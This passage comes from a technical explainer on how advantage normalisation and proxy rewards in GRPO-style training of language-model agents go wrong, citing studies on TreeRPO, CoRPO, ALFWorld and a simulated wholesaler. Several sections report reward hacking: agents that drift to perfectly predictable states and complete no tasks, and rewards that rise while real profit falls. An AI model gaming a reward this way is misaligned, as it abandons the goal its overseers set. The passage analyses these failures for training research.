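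The evidence for the individual terms is incomplete. In a separate test, a run without the gating factor got worse but did not collapse, so gating may not be what prevents collapse. Verma paused the run without the search penalty at step 250, too early to confirm that this penalty stops excessive searching. The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger gap than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. Some of the original plateau was unrelated to the reward, since allowing the agent four turns per question raised accuracy by about 15 points on questions that need several searches.

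### A good decision that lowers profit

A proxy can also fail when it scores a decision without counting its consequences. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, trained models to do the buying for a simulated produce wholesaler over 90 days. They first rewarded individual decisions about restocking onions. The reward rose during training, but profit over the 90 days fell.

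The onion orders affected the rest of the business because products share delivery trucks with minimum order sizes and every purchase draws on the same cash. Large orders could also exceed the storage space. In early versions trained on examples, the warehouse refused up to 306 cases of produce per quarter. The researchers therefore switched to rewards based on profit at the end of the quarter, which includes these costs. Profit was a much better measure of the goal, but comparing it within small groups caused a different problem, described at the end of this section.

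### Dividing by a small standard deviation

GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards in a group, so the scores 0, 0, 1, 1 and the scores 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 both give advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. *TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives this example. Its method splits a solution into up to three steps and samples eight continuations at each step. A checker marks the finished answers 0 or 1, and each earlier step gets the average score of its continuations. Two steps that lead to success 49% and 51% of the time are practically equal, so their advantages should not differ this much.

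Yang and colleagues replace the standard deviation with $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean score. The advantages are then ±2 in the first group and ±0.04 in the second. For binary rewards, $\mu(1-\mu)$ is the variance, and GRPO divides by its square root, so the replacement changes GRPO's scaling for binary rewards, although they describe it as keeping that scaling. By the group-standard-deviation identity, dividing by the variance leaves an update of $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$, with no factor to shrink it in lopsided groups. In very large groups, this update maximises the log-odds of success.

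The fix also fails when the mean is close to 0 or 1. Suppose seven of eight steps never lead to a correct answer and score 0, while the eighth does so in one of its eight continuations and scores 0.125. The eighth step gets an advantage of 7.1, almost as much as the 8.0 it would get if all eight continuations were correct. Dividing by $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ instead would avoid most of this problem, because the two advantages would be 0.88 and 2.65. Binary rewards would still give the same advantages as in GRPO.

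Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way and measured an average accuracy of 35.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, 2.9 points above GRPO, with answers 18.1% shorter. The new divisor may have contributed little to these gains, because the method also scores intermediate steps and can produce up to 512 finished answers per question, compared with eight for GRPO. It also discards groups whose scores span 0.1 or less, so it would never train on the group with scores of 0.49 and 0.51.

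### How a tiny bonus took over training

The agents that Wang trained on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks, show how much damage this division can do. Their bonuses for more accurate predictions added up to at most 0.1 per episode, compared with 10 for completing a task.

Even this small bonus mattered because the agents often failed. When every attempt in a group fails, the task rewards are equal and only small terms distinguish the samples. GRPO rescales these differences within each group, so shrinking the bonus does not weaken its effect unless it becomes small compared with other terms, such as the penalty for invalid actions.

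The training software made this worse by treating each step of an episode as a separate sample. The bonuses nearly cancel over a whole episode, but they still differ from step to step. With four episodes of up to 50 steps, a group could contain 200 samples. The largest possible advantage among $n$ samples is $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.5 for four samples and about 14 for 200. Wang measured positive and negative advantages of 5 to 9 in size, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Cutting the weight of the bonus from 0.1 to 0.01 left the advantages almost unchanged, and the agents still failed completely.

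The bonus favoured situations that were easy to predict. As the agents moved towards these situations, they completed fewer tasks. Every attempt then failed in more of the groups, which gave the bonus still more influence. Eventually the agents predicted their observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem, a thought experiment in which an agent that minimises surprise goes into a dark room and stays there.

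This happened to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, Wang also changed the components one at a time and tested each result on 140 games:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 42.9% |
| GRPO with bonus | 0.7% |
| GRPO with bonus, discarding groups where every attempt failed | 40.7% |
| Mean subtracted but no division, with bonus | 52.9% |
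| Mean subtracted but no division, no bonus | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the bonus still had no measurable benefit, since the agent without it did at least as well. Most of these results come from single runs with an uncertainty of about eight points either way, so the last two rows can't be ranked. The fall to 0.7% is far larger than that uncertainty could explain.

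Agents trained with RLOO, PPO, or a method that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch also avoided collapse when the bonus was added. An agent trained with another method that divides by the standard deviation within each group collapsed. Dividing within groups caused collapse only when it was done early. When Wang switched it off 70 steps after an agent had stopped completing tasks, the success rate stayed at zero.

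Amplification alone reduced the agent's success but did not eliminate it. When Wang replaced the bonus with random numbers of the same variance, which the agent could not influence, success in tests during training was 23.4%, compared with 49.5% without a bonus. The agent stopped completing tasks altogether only when it could earn the amplified bonus by changing its behaviour.

This also happened when the task reward was graded. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents earn a continuous score for how well their purchase matches a request. Adding the prediction bonus reduced the share of perfect purchases from 60.4% to 1.0% in a small version of the shop and from 29.2% to 0.5% in a large one. In the small version, removing the division brought the share back to 59.4%.

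### Failed answers with positive advantages

Subtracting the group mean can seem to reward failure even without the division. Suppose rewards below 0 mean that an answer is wrong, and four answers get −0.9, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.3. Their mean is −0.7, so the last answer gets an advantage of +0.4 although it is wrong. In *The Peril of Preference*, Garg and Venkatesh (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of programs. The model rated each program from 0 to 10, and its reward depended on how clearly the ratings favoured the correct one. In a batch from early in training, 18% of all rollouts were failures with a positive advantage.

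Their method, Correctness Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), sets a minimum for the baseline:

$$b = \max\left(R_{\text{min}},\; \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\right),$$

where $R_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct. In the example, $R_{\text{min}}$ is 0 and all four advantages are negative, from −0.9 to −0.3. Once the group mean rises above the threshold, the baseline is the mean again, so only better-than-average answers get positive advantages.

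This guarantees the sign of the advantage, but it does not stop a failed answer from becoming more likely. While the mean is below $R_{\text{min}}$, the baseline is a constant, so it does not affect the average update. In the earlier policy with a separate parameter for each answer, training still favours any answer that scores above the expected reward. CoRPO pushes the worse answers down so much more than the less bad one that the less bad one becomes more likely. To remove that preference, the trainer would have to change the reward. Whether that is desirable depends on the proxy, because partial credit also helps a model that has not yet succeeded by reinforcing its least bad failures.

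CoRPO can still change the noise in training and which answers gain probability in a particular update. Its results compared with GRPO were mixed. On pairs with one correct program, Pass@16 fell from 87.1% with GRPO to 83.2% with CoRPO when the correct program came first, and was 86.3% with both methods when it came second. On pairs unlike those in training, CoRPO's Pass@16 was higher than GRPO's, at 56.0% versus 50.0% when both programs were wrong and 95.8% versus 89.6% when both were right. Each gain amounts to about three pairs.

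A coarser reward had a larger effect. When Garg and Venkatesh reduced the reward scale from ten levels to four, average accuracy over 16 attempts on the training task rose from 37% to 56%, although Pass@16 fell from 85% to 83%. They suggest that scores on the finer scale were often close together, which made the advantages very small.

### One crash in a group of four

An extreme score can distort a group as badly as very small differences between scores can. In their main training runs, Bansal and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B take over a recorded business on a morning between day 60 and day 85 and run it until the end of the quarter. Four attempts from the same morning formed a group. One version used RLOO, with profit in thousands of dollars as the reward. An attempt that broke off because of a malformed command or an overlong output scored −65.

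Suppose one attempt crashes, for a reward of -65, and the other three each lose $20,000, for a reward of -20. The RLOO baseline for each completed attempt is then $(-20-20-65)/3 = -35$, so each gets an advantage of +15 despite its loss. In training, the 26 completed attempts in groups with a crash had an average advantage of +15.3, and some of them had earned over $3,000 less than the recorded run. Differences in profit between completed attempts were much smaller than this advantage. In groups where some completed attempts beat the recorded profit and others did not, the better ones earned only $721 more on average, or 0.7 on the reward scale.

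The other version used a binary reward, 1 for finishing with more profit than the recorded run and 0 otherwise, with MaxRL's advantages. An attempt that finished then gained nothing from another attempt's crash unless it also beat the recorded profit. Over four updates from the same starting points, the share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69% with the dollar reward, while the binary version ended at 94%. Each update used 16 attempts, so these final shares are 11 and 15 attempts.

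Crashes increased despite a heavy penalty for them. The researchers suspect that the dollar reward reinforced attempts that avoided crashing but whose long outputs only just stayed within the limit. Output length rose from 4,181 to 10,506 tokens per call over six updates, though the last two updates started from earlier days, which may have made the task harder. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the crashed attempts were often long too and had even larger negative advantages.

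The two versions differed in how they computed advantages as well as in the reward, so the comparison does not show that a binary reward was necessary. A milder penalty would also have reduced the distortion. If a crash scored −25, each survivor in the example would get an advantage of +1.7. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would not solve the problem, because it would shrink both the survivors' +15 to about +0.6 and a $721 difference between them to about 0.04.

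With the binary reward, however, half of the 16 groups gave no update because all the scores within each of those groups were equal. The benefit for the business was also uncertain. On a business the model had not seen in training, the average loss per quarter was $4,495 after binary training and $5,984 without it, a difference of $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133. The researchers did not run the dollar-trained model on that business.
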